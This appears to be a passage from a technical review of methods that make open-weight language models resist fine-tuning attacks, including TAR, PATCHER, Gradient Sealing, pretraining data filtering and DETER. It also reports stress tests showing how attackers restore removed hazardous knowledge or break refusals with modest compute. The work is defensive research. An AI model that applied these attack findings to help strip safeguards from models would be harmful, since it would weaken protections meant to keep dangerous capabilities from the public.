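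For facts in language models, selectivity appears to be a better guide to resistance than distance. It predicted recovery much better in the experiments from *Distance Is Not Enough* (see the section on distance). It would help to know how far CIR moves the weights, and whether scaling the same edit down removes its resistance.

CIR may also not work on every capability. It works on facts because each fact depends on features that are rare in other text. Sondej and Yang expect tendencies such as deceptiveness to be more difficult, because their features appear in many kinds of text. CIR would treat those features as common and leave them in place.

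## Training a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks

The methods discussed so far give an edit some property at the released weights, such as length, flatness or selectivity, in the hope that the edit will survive further training. A more direct approach is to include that training in the loss. The developer repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model to recover the target capability, measures how much comes back, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack recovers less.

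An inner loop imitates the attacker's fine-tuning, and an outer loop changes the weights so that the inner loop fails. Let $a$ be a simulated attack drawn from a collection $\mathcal{A}$, and let $a(\theta)$ be the weights it produces when it starts from $\theta$. The objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \lambda_a\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{A}}\big[L_{\text{after}}(a(\theta))\big]+\lambda_r\,L_r(\theta)$$

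where $L_{\text{after}}$ is low if the attacked copy still lacks the target capability, $L_r$ is the retain loss, and the two coefficients set the balance.

Relearning resistance depends on the attack that works with the least effort, but this objective averages over the attacks that the developer thought of and was able to simulate. Suppose 25 of 26 attacks reach only 28% accuracy on hazardous questions and the last one reaches 65%. A real attacker will use that last attack, but the average is 29.4%, which makes the defense look successful.

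### One round of training

1. Copy the current weights.
2. Fine-tune the copy on forget-set text for $K$ steps with an ordinary loss.
3. Compute $L_{\text{after}}$ on the attacked copy, using forget-set text held back from the attack, and take its gradient.
4. Compute the gradient of the retain loss at the original, unattacked weights.
5. Discard the copy and update the original weights with both gradients.

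The third step is harder than it looks, because the developer needs to know how the result of the attack depends on the weights it started from. For an attack by gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{after}}(a(\theta)) = (I-\eta H_0)(I-\eta H_1)\cdots(I-\eta H_{K-1})\,\nabla L_{\text{after}}(\theta_K)$$

where $\theta_K$ stands for the attacked weights and $H_k$ is the Hessian of the attacker's loss at step $k$. Computing this product takes too much time and memory for a large language model. The usual first-order approximation leaves out all the brackets. It takes the gradient at the attacked copy and applies it to the original weights unchanged.

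The quadratic loss used earlier shows why the simulated attack matters. Suppose an edit has moved the weights a distance of 1 along each of three directions, the attacker uses a learning rate of 0.005, and the developer wants to raise the forget loss. The table shows how strongly the gradient pushes the weights further along each direction:

| Curvature | No simulated attack | After 64 attack steps, first-order | After 64 attack steps, exact |
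|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.53 |

Plain gradient ascent moves the weights most along the steepest direction, where an attacker can reverse the edit fastest. The simulated attack has already reversed that part of the edit, so the outer loop moves the weights mainly along the flattest direction. The approximation ranks the directions in the same order as the outer loop but overestimates the update along the middle one.

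### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, used this idea to block a task. They wanted adapting the model to a harmful task to be so laborious that an adversary would rather start from scratch. Their measure is the advantage that a pretrained model gives an attacker who has $n$ examples:

$$E_n(\theta)=\max_f M\big(f(\theta,D_n)\big)-\max_f M\big(f(\theta_{\text{rand}},D_n)\big)$$

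Here $f$ is a fine-tuning procedure, $D_n$ is the set of examples, $M$ is performance on the harmful task, and $\theta_{\text{rand}}$ is a network with random weights. If $E_n$ is zero or negative, pretraining has given the attacker no advantage over starting from random weights. The researchers defined a similar measure based on computing time but did not test it.

The researchers trained BERT-tiny, a very small language model, on short professional biographies. They wanted the model to remain able to identify a person's profession but be hard to fine-tune to identify the person's gender. They first replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their", because otherwise even a randomly initialized network could learn to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples.

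The researchers also let the simulated attacker recalibrate the model's outputs before they computed the loss. Otherwise, training could have rewarded a model for always choosing the wrong answer to questions with two possible answers, and an attacker could have recovered the right answers by flipping its outputs.

Even when the attacker could try 50 combinations of settings at test time, the protected model learned the gender task about as slowly as a random network, regardless of the number of examples. The same training without the inner loop that simulates an attack gave no protection. Simulating 16 attack steps during training was enough, although the real attacker could take up to 1,000. This suggested that short simulated attacks could protect a model against much longer ones, but the evidence came from one tiny model and one pair of tasks.

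### TAR

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the two-level objective to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), first uses an ordinary suppression method to push the model's activations on hazardous text towards random vectors. It then runs 750 rounds of simulated attacks, each 64 steps long.

The attacks use different data. One kind trains on harmless text before training on the forget set. To save compute, TAR also treats intermediate points in each 64-step run as shorter attacks and includes a sample of them in the loss. It uses the first-order approximation throughout.

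Henderson and colleagues had trained their model to raise the attacker's loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this on a language model, the attacker's loss shot up in the first few steps, but at later steps it was low again. They therefore maximised the entropy of the attacked copy's predictions instead:

$$-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability of the next token $v$. Entropy is highest when all tokens are equally probable. With this loss, the simulated attacker eventually failed at every step of its run. The retain term combines the ordinary loss on harmless text with a penalty for changing the model's activations on that text.

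The researchers also trained versions without one of the two stages. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions before and after fine-tuning attacks, averaged over 26 attacks that mostly lasted 500 steps, and general knowledge (MMLU) before the attacks:

| Version | Biology before | Biology after | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| Initial suppression only | 27.3% | 61.6% | 59.7% |
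| Simulated attacks only | 47.3% | 35.5% | 62.5% |
| Both (TAR) | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

Most of the suppression came from the initial stage, and training against simulated attacks made the capability harder to relearn. The accuracy of an RMU-edited model rose from 31.2% to 64.9% under the same attacks. TAR did even better on chemistry and cybersecurity, where accuracy after the attacks was 27.1% and 28.6%, respectively.

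TAR's biology model scored more than twelve points lower on general knowledge. Giving the simulated attacks a quarter of the weight in the loss limited the drop to about five points, but accuracy after the attacks rose to 39.9%. Training also required eight large data-centre GPUs.

The real attacks lowered accuracy on biology in the version trained only on simulated attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues report that when TAR kept hazardous knowledge low after an attack, general knowledge was low too. They consider this acceptable because keeping the model useful is the attacker's problem. But a harmless user whose data happens to include some forget-set text could also end up with a damaged model.

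The biology model could still learn from clean data in another field. Fine-tuning it on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its score on the hazardous questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

TAR did less well at protecting refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time on the TAR model and 72.5% of the time on the ordinary Llama model.

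### Later tests of TAR

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined TAR and RepNoise. Changing the random seed, the training software, the learning-rate schedule, the prompt template or the fine-tuning data was enough to overturn conclusions from the original evaluations.

Tamirisa and colleagues traced part of the problem to a bug in their data-loading code. It ignored the seeds they chose, so their test attacks presented examples in orders that the simulated attacks had already used. After they fixed the bug, TAR still resisted 500 steps of fine-tuning in nearly all their attacks, but its resistance at 1,000 steps varied with the order of the data. They also found that their retain data contained a lot of forget-set material, which had left the original TAR model vulnerable to some prompts. Retraining on cleaned data removed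 this weakness.

Other researchers needed far fewer steps. In the comparison across learning rates described earlier, about 66 steps were enough, perhaps partly because that attack trained on exam questions. TAR also failed to protect the image classifiers that Siddiqui and colleagues tested.

### Changing what the attack can use

RepNoise, from Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, has the same aim as TAR but does not simulate an attack. It tries to remove the information in the model's activations that an attacker's training could build on. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes three parts of its loss, which one can write as

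$$L_r-\beta L_f+\alpha N_f$$

The first term preserves harmless abilities, and the second makes harmful text less predictable. In the third, $N_f$ measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise. The method applies this measure across many layers so that the suppression doesn't depend on a single layer. But Deeb and Roger overcame the method with a wide enough search over training settings.

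**MUDMAN**, from Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, combines a simulated attacker with selective edits. Where TAR starts a fresh attack in every round, MUDMAN keeps training one attacked copy over many rounds and updates the main model between its steps. If $g_u$ is the unlearning gradient for a weight and $g_r$ is a running average of its retain gradients, MUDMAN uses

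$$g=\begin{cases}g_u & \text{if } g_u \text{ and } g_r \text{ have the same sign}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

To a first approximation, each remaining change should lower the retain loss or leave it unchanged. MUDMAN also rescales the unlearning gradient to a fixed length, because the gradient otherwise shrinks late in training and slows unlearning.

Sondej and colleagues suggest that the attacked copy helps because ordinary unlearning may leave the harmful mechanisms dormant, and gradients cannot locate them in that state. Fine-tuning the copy reactivates the mechanisms, so the next unlearning gradient can locate them.

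MUDMAN outperformed TAR by 40%, and most of this improvement came from the masking. But the comparison used TAR without its initial suppression stage, and the largest of the three models had about a billion weights. The researchers also chose each method's settings through hundreds of trials that all ended with the same relearning run. The result therefore shows how well each method works when tuned against one known attack.

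**AntiDote** (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2025) replaces the simulated fine-tuning run with a second network. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) says this network learns to generate harmful LoRA weights, while the main model learns to stay safe when they are added. This avoids dozens of training steps per round. However, a real attacker can retrain every weight, which allows many changes that a low-rank update cannot represent.

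### Longer simulated attacks

The same 2026 paper introduces **PATCHER**, which makes longer simulated attacks affordable by reusing them. It fine-tunes a copy on harmful examples for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, $\delta$. It then trains the main model for 1,000 steps to give safe answers both with and without that change:

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta)+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

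Fifteen such rounds take 4,500 attack steps, whereas running a new 300-step attack before every defence step would take 4.5 million. PATCHER needed 2.25 hours of GPU time on a small Qwen model, compared with 2.5 for TAR and one for ordinary safety training.

The researchers then attacked the protected models with 2,000 steps of full fine-tuning on a mixture of harmful examples and school mathematics. PATCHER's simulated attacks had used examples from a dataset called BeaverTails. The table shows how often the attacked models gave harmful answers to one set of test prompts:

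| Source of the attacker's harmful examples | Ordinary safety training | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56% | 91% | 18% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70% | 92% | 37% |
| Toxic-DPO | 76% | 97% | 71% |

PATCHER worked well when the real attack resembled the simulated one, but with the Toxic-DPO examples it barely improved on ordinary safety training. It did somewhat better on two other sets of test prompts. TAR did worse than no special defence, though the developers of a rival method had trained the version tested.

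Training against simulated attacks of 50 steps gave little protection. Increasing this to 300 steps gave much more, but the gains diminished beyond that. PATCHER's protection weakened when the attacker had more examples.

### Blocking capabilities the model does not yet have

In September 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues tried to stop a model from learning material it had never seen (*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*). They wanted the ratio $\rho$ defined earlier to be above 1, meaning that the protected model would learn the material more slowly than a never-trained reference model.

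Gradient Sealing first fine-tunes a disposable copy of the model on examples of the forbidden subject and records which internal gates respond most. Each gate passes its input $u$ through a function called SiLU, and gradients flowing back through the gate are multiplied by that function's slope, which is 0.5 at $u=0$, about −0.03 at $u=-5$ and about −0.0004 at $u=-10$. The method then returns to the original weights and trains the selected gates to have strongly negative inputs on the forbidden subject, so that later training on it can hardly change them. Two further loss terms suppress forbidden answers and preserve other abilities.

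The researchers tested this on models that had learned nothing about 20 of TOFU's invented authors. The attacker then taught the models facts about those 20. For the largest model, Qwen3.5-9B, extraction strength after five epochs was 91% without a defence. Gradient Sealing lowered it to 45% when the developer had trained on exactly the facts that the attacker later used. When the developer had trained on other facts about the same authors, extraction strength was 93%, so the defence did not help. On Llama-3.2-1B, Gradient Sealing helped even with different facts, lowering extraction strength from 16.3% to 12.4%.

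They also applied the method to Zephyr-7B, which already had the hazardous knowledge. After 125 updates on biology texts, the protected model scored 34.1% on WMDP biology, and an RMU-edited model scored nearly the same, 34.8%. This attack used a learning rate of 0.000004 and was probably too weak to show which defence was better, since Łucki and colleagues had already largely undone RMU on Zephyr in about thirty updates.

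### Wider and longer attacks on refusals

Most large stress tests of these defences measure whether a model still refuses harmful requests. They provide less evidence about knowledge that a developer has tried to remove, but they show how much an attacker gains by varying the attack.

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights. They used nine attacks and tried up to 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model. A model's score was its most harmful result, on a scale from 0 to 1, among attacks that lowered its general ability by at most 10%. Every model scored above 0.74. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with special defences, including TAR, tested using the weights that each defence's developers had released.

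Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, changed only the length and learning rate of the attack. They applied six defences to four models and fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for 3,375 steps at each of three learning rates. The model became more harmful in all 72 defended runs, by an average of 0.372 on the same kind of scale. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

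Two of the six defences, Booster and CTRAP, simulate a single attack step during training. CTRAP is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. But after harmful fine-tuning, the harmfulness score of a Zephyr model protected with CTRAP rose from 0.03 to 0.52, while its general ability fell only from 57% to 50%.

One defence, VAA, held on one model, Zephyr. VAA trains against small changes to the weights, and it kept Zephyr's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout. But the defended model scored only 42.5% on general ability before the attack, compared with 66.4% for the original. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack once and did not test TAR.

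Some attacks do not need fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested two known attacks of this kind on models protected with TAR and with SEAM, a defence meant to damage the model if someone fine-tunes it for harmful use. On one set of harmful requests, the stronger attack raised the success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 2% to 73% with SEAM, and from 5% to 26% with TAR. Without either defence, the same attack succeeded 85% of the time. Across all tests of the protected models, the two attacks succeeded between 16% and 96% of the time.

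These figures count a request as successful if any of up to 96 variations of the attack worked, so a single attempt would succeed less often. TAR clearly helped here, even though Kuo and colleagues trained it with inner loops of only 4 to 16 steps. SEAM resisted far less, because the knowledge was still in the weights and the attacker only had to get past the refusal. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, likewise argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete measure of safety for open models.

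### Why resistance does not carry over

The simulated attacks are usually too narrow. When Tamirisa and colleagues left out the attack that trains on harmless text before the forget set, real attacks of that type brought accuracy on WMDP biology to 58.7%, compared with 29.7% when the simulation included them. They see this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them. With an open model, developers can do this only before release. PATCHER's results with Toxic-DPO and Gradient Sealing's results with different facts also show that the defense depends on the simulated data.

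The outer loop can also succeed by making the attacker's gradients uninformative, without removing the capability the attacker wants to recover. TAR's entropy loss is meant to hold the attacker's loss on a high plateau, and in one 1,000-step attack that loss never fell below 7. Such a plateau stops an attacker who follows the gradient from that exact starting point, but an attacker with different data or a different optimiser may get off it. Small differences between runs may also determine when an attack leaves the plateau, which would explain why the order of the data mattered so much at 1,000 steps.

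Gradient Sealing has a similar weakness. In one Qwen model, it reduced the average slope of the selected gates by only about a quarter on forbidden text. In a separate experiment, the researchers blocked all updates through the 10% of channels that responded most, and the model still learned about three quarters as much as before. Optimisers such as Adam, which enlarge the steps for weights with small gradients, could weaken the protection further.

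The simulated attacks are also short. In the quadratic example above, 53% of the loss added along the flattest direction remains after a 64-step attack, but only 0.7% remains after 500 steps. TAR did better, usually resisting for 500 steps, and lengthening its simulated attacks from 8 to 64 steps made the plateau higher and longer. Real networks evidently have regions that slow an attacker more than a quadratic loss does. Still, a developer has to choose the length of the simulated attack before release, and an attacker can then choose a longer one.

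Making simulated attacks longer does not make up for a lack of variety in them. PATCHER's developers suggest that the benefit of longer simulations levels off because simulated and real attacks train on different data, so the weights they produce move further apart with every step.

Zloczower and colleagues recommend plotting an attack's success against its length to see whether doubling the length makes a difference, as researchers already do for attacks on a model's inputs. It probably would for most of these defences. According to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers test them.

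### Whether raising the cost is enough

Defenders can reply that they never promised a guarantee. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can eventually get around TAR, and they present it as one safeguard among several. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi and colleagues accept that such methods could make attacks harder, but warn against relying on them too much. Like locks and passwords, these methods can be useful without stopping every attack.

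The measured increases in attackers' work have been small so far. At the attacker's best learning rate, TAR raised the number of steps needed to restore hazardous biology knowledge from 10 to 66. Training with TAR used 48,000 simulated attack steps. The two kinds of steps aren't equally large, but the developer clearly did far more work than the attacker had to.

The longest attack by Zloczower and colleagues used 27,000 training examples, counting repeats. If each example were 500 tokens long, that would be 13.5 million tokens, less than a hundred-thousandth of a pretraining run on two trillion. No defence for a large language model has come close to the original aim of making an attacker prefer to train a model from scratch.

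Making a capability slightly harder to relearn can still prevent people from restoring it by accident. For example, training on economics left TAR's suppression almost intact, although economics is much further from the forget set than the general-biology texts that reversed RMU's suppression. Whether this protection is worth a twelve-point loss in general knowledge depends on how the developer expects people to use the model.

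Finding a working attack may take more effort than running it. Hossain and colleagues allowed up to 360 training runs per model, and someone with little experience might give up long before that. But only one person has to succeed, because anyone who restores the capability can publish the new weights.

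## Preventing the capability from forming during pretraining

The methods described so far all start from a model that has already learned the target capability. A developer who controls pretraining can instead keep the relevant text out of the training data or restrict which weights learn from it. With a perfect filter, the released model would be the never-trained reference model, so its relearning ratio $\rho$ would be 1.

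### Why missing knowledge takes longer to restore

Training on ten general biology texts was enough to undo RMU because the weights still held the answers. If a model never learned those answers, such texts cannot supply them. The attacker then has to collect material that covers the subject and train the model on it long enough for the model to learn it.

A model that never learned a subject would still learn it faster than an untrained network, because it has already learned the language, much of the vocabulary and the neighbouring subjects. The two-weight model from the section on distance, with output $abx$, gives a rough idea of how much faster this can be. At a learning rate of 0.5, relearning took 13 steps when both weights were close to zero, but only 3 when $b$ still had its trained value of 1.

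Now let $a$ stand for what is specific to the target subject and $b$ for general knowledge that the model can also learn from permitted text. Filtering leaves $a$ at zero, but training on permitted text still raises $b$. If $b$ reaches 0.5, relearning takes 5 steps. If it reaches 1, relearning takes 3 steps, the same number as after an edit that suppressed the capability by setting $a$ to zero. Filtering should therefore give the most protection when the target capability depends on knowledge that the model can't learn from the rest of the training data.

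### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project of the research group EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), is the largest open test of filtering training data as a defense against fine-tuning attacks. The researchers trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, and filtered out text related to the WMDP biology questions.

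Their filter has two stages:

1. A language model extracts key terms from the 24,453 papers in the WMDP biology forget set. A simple text search then looks for these terms in every training document. About 92% of the documents contain too few of them to need any further check.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those it scores as hazardous. The researchers had trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents.

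Because the text search handled most documents, filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the search flagged, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

The researchers found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original exam. They therefore used two other tests. The first had 868 questions whose answers other models could not guess from the choices alone. In the second, the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored above chance on the first test, where circuit breakers suppressed the knowledge more than filtering did, and at about chance on the second. Filtering did not reduce general knowledge outside biology.

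The fine-tuning attack trained models on the forget set for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted it more than ten times as long as models protected by circuit breakers. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breakers but did not raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. So filtering works well against the risk that harmless users might restore a capability by accident.

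The attack was still small, using about 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that such a run takes about ten hours on a single data-centre GPU and costs around $50. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run several thousand more at little extra cost. They expect getting the data to be harder, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make and truly dangerous material would be more difficult to assemble.

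The type of data an attacker trains on matters as well as the amount. In the comparison across learning rates described earlier, a model pretrained on filtered data passed 60% on WMDP biology after only about 126 steps of training on exam questions. The 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* used research papers and a single learning rate, so they are not a reliable estimate of the least training an attacker needs.

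Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that an expert could answer from memory and a layperson could answer after reading one abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breakers made them much worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right passage could also read it without the model's help. That is a fair reply for a single fact, but perhaps less so for a long task in which the model has to combine many passages.

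They also tried to strengthen the filter by training on false statements about hazardous biology. This made relearning slightly slower at best, and it often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions, perhaps because the false texts still taught the vocabulary.

Filtering seems to work better for knowledge than for tendencies. Other researchers had removed toxic text from pretraining data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can be rude, or try to comply with a harmful request, without precise knowledge, whereas a scientific fact comes from a few documents.

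### Filtering single tokens

A document filter keeps or discards a whole text, even if only one paragraph concerns the forbidden subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to stop them from learning medicine while still letting them learn biology, a neighbouring subject.

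They tried two versions. In the first, called loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but gets no training signal for predicting them. In the second, called removal, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model never sees it. To label the tokens, they used an interpretability tool that splits a model's activations into features people can often recognise, such as "references to health". They then used those labels to train a classifier that takes much less compute to run, and applied it to the whole training set.

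Token filtering raised the loss on medical text as much as document filtering did, but harmed performance on biology less. For the largest model, removing tokens reduced medical ability to the level of an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less compute, compared with about 30 times less for document filtering.

The factor of 7,000 measures how thoroughly filtering kept the model from learning medicine. Filtering had a much smaller effect on relearning. Rathi and Radford tuned the relearning attack for each model and counted the medical tokens each needed to match the unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion weights, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model, the one trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and the one trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many.

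That last figure is hard to reconcile with the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*. The choice of target may explain some of the difference. Medicine is a broad subject that shares much of its content with ordinary text, so a filtered model retains much of the knowledge needed to relearn it. Rathi and Radford also measured recovery by how well the model predicted medical papers, which depends on the papers' style as well as their facts.

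Removing tokens about a subject from the pretraining data made models easier to train to refuse questions about it, though one might expect their ignorance to make this harder. After the same refusal training, these models refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and they did not become noticeably more likely to refuse other requests. Models pretrained with document filtering were poor at learning to distinguish medical questions from other requests.

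### Confining a subject to removable weights

Filters miss some documents, and the model learns from those. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of the same name that lets the model train on the target subject but controls which weights learn it. The developer can then delete those weights.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant called selective gradient masking. It reserves a few attention heads and neurons in each layer for the target subject and treats the training text in three ways:

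| Training text | Weights the model uses | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as harmless | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The second row prepares the rest of the model to work without them.

The method can improve on a filter in the case shown in the third row. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the target subject mostly updates them too, because they already handle that subject. Shilov and colleagues measured how much Spanish still leaked into the other weights of a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the target. When 144 million Spanish tokens had no label, the model after deletion knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model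 would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% as many. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

A larger experiment trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and targeted biology. One filter removed only the biology articles. A stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The researchers then fine-tuned each model until its loss on biology matched that of an unfiltered model:

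| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU after ordinary pretraining | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Strict filtering | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Masking resisted relearning as well as the strict filter and preserved more knowledge of neighbouring sciences, but it needed about 5% more compute to reach the same general performance. Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million, and relearning took roughly two thirds as much biology text.

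The method also gives the developer two models from one training run. Trusted researchers could use the full version, and the public could download the version without the reserved weights.

### DETER: suppression in the middle of pretraining

Even a perfect filter only makes relearning as slow as learning for the first time. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) uses some of the filtered-out documents as negative examples during pretraining to try to make relearning even slower.

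They followed the medical setup of Rathi and Radford. A classifier ranked web documents by medical content, and the researchers removed the highest-ranked ones until they had taken out 20% of all tokens. Models with 113 million to 1,030 million weights then trained on the rest. Every 50 steps, DETER adds one step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of the removed text. In plain gradient descent, the ordinary step and the added step would be

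$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{pre}}(\theta)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+c\,\eta\,\nabla L_f(\theta)$$

Here $L_{\text{pre}}$ is the loss on the filtered training text, $L_f$ is the loss on the removed medical text, and $c$ sets the strength of the suppression. The value of $c$ was 5 for the three smaller models and 3 for the largest. The extra steps add about 2% to the compute.

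Adam and Muon use running averages of past gradients, called the optimiser's state, to compute each step. DETER keeps one state for ordinary steps and another for suppression steps, although both kinds of step change the same weights. If they shared one state, gradients meant to damage medical predictions would also distort later ordinary steps.

To measure resistance, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each model on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research. They counted the tokens it needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size, using the best learning rate they found for each model. The first four columns of results are in millions of tokens:

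| Weights | Filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | DETER | DETER relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.1 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.1 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.5 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.4 times |

DETER is the only method in the table that clearly makes medicine harder to learn than filtering does, and the ratio of tokens needed against DETER to tokens needed against filtering rises steeply with model size. But on the largest model, the attacker still needed only 2.09 million tokens against DETER, about 0.01% of what the model saw in pretraining. Each attack step used about 41,000 tokens, so the attacker needed about 51 steps against DETER and two or three against filtering. With so few steps against filtering, one more would lower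 the ratio from 20 to about 15.

The larger models were also pretrained for longer, since each model got about 20 tokens per weight. As a share of pretraining, the attack on DETER took 0.017%, 0.010%, 0.015% and 0.010%, from the smallest model to the largest. By that measure, resistance did not grow with model size.

These counts probably understate how much training it takes to regain medical knowledge. At 521 million weights, the filtered model matched the unfiltered one on PubMed text after 0.12 million tokens, but its loss on the correct answers to medical questions had not improved. It had learned the style of medical papers without learning the medicine. The DETER model's loss on those answers fell but was still higher than the filtered model's.

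Glarou and Jaggi also continued the attack on the largest model to about 16 million tokens. The DETER model still did worse on medical questions than the model with filtered documents, but it no longer did worse than the model with filtered tokens. Nobody has yet combined DETER with token filtering.

### The same loss after pretraining

Gradient ascent works in DETER, although it does poorly as an ordinary unlearning method. Glarou and Jaggi also applied the same loss, on the same medical documents, to a 521-million-weight model that had already been trained on filtered data. They replaced the ordinary training steps with a penalty for changing predictions on permitted text. Relearning then took only 1.06 times as many tokens as after filtering alone, compared with 13.5 times for DETER.

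The two models had lost about the same small amount of general ability, but DETER had suppressed medicine much more. It left the loss on PubMed text 11.1 above the unfiltered model's, while the later edit left it 0.47 above. So the comparison mainly shows that a finished model can undergo very little gradient ascent before its other abilities suffer, whereas a model still in pretraining can undergo a great deal.

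A high loss on medical text does not by itself explain the resistance to relearning. In one test on a model with 224 million weights, the researchers let ordinary training and suppression share one optimiser state instead of keeping separate states. PubMed loss rose by 25 instead of 8, but relearning took only 2.5 times as many tokens as after filtering, compared with 3.4 times with separate states. Nearly all of the additional medical loss disappeared within the first few attack steps. Sharing the state also raised biology loss by 54 instead of 2.

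Starting suppression early does not explain the resistance to relearning either. When Glarou and Jaggi kept the number of suppression steps the same but began 60% of the way through pretraining, resistance rose at every model size they tested. At 521 million weights, it rose from 13.5 to 16 times the resistance from filtering. Starting early did less damage to the models' knowledge of biology, which is a reason to prefer it in larger models.

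The ordinary training between suppression steps may explain why the suppression is hard to reverse. It repairs general abilities, but the filtered text contains little medicine that could repair the medical ones. It also acts like a very long fine-tuning run on harmless data, so any suppression that such data could undo has probably been undone before release, and the next suppression step can suppress any medical ability that returned. This would resemble training against a simulated attacker, with pretraining as the attack. Glarou and Jaggi have not tested this explanation.

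### Protein models with filtered training data

Developers of open biological models also rely on filtering. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson note this about Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences. In October 2026 AISI published a study of how well filtering works for proteins. AISI's summary of the study, *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), calls filtering "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable".

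The study, by Maiwald and colleagues, is the source of the cost estimate cited above. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids in the chain, much as a text model predicts words. The researchers trained versions of ESM-2, a widely used design, with 8 million to 3 billion weights. Their strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the sequences.

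Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. The effect grew with model size, because larger unfiltered models had learned more about viruses. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, most of the loss came from one viral family, the retroviruses, and performance on some other families hardly changed.

Then the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral sequences they had withheld. The largest model predicted viral sequences as well as its unfiltered counterpart after 12 to 20 hours on one data-centre GPU, which cost $47 to $79. At the same hourly price, recovery in the model with 650 million weights would cost about $15. Recovery took at most 0.4% as many tokens as pretraining. These figures are upper bounds on what recovery requires, since the researchers tried only one kind of attack.

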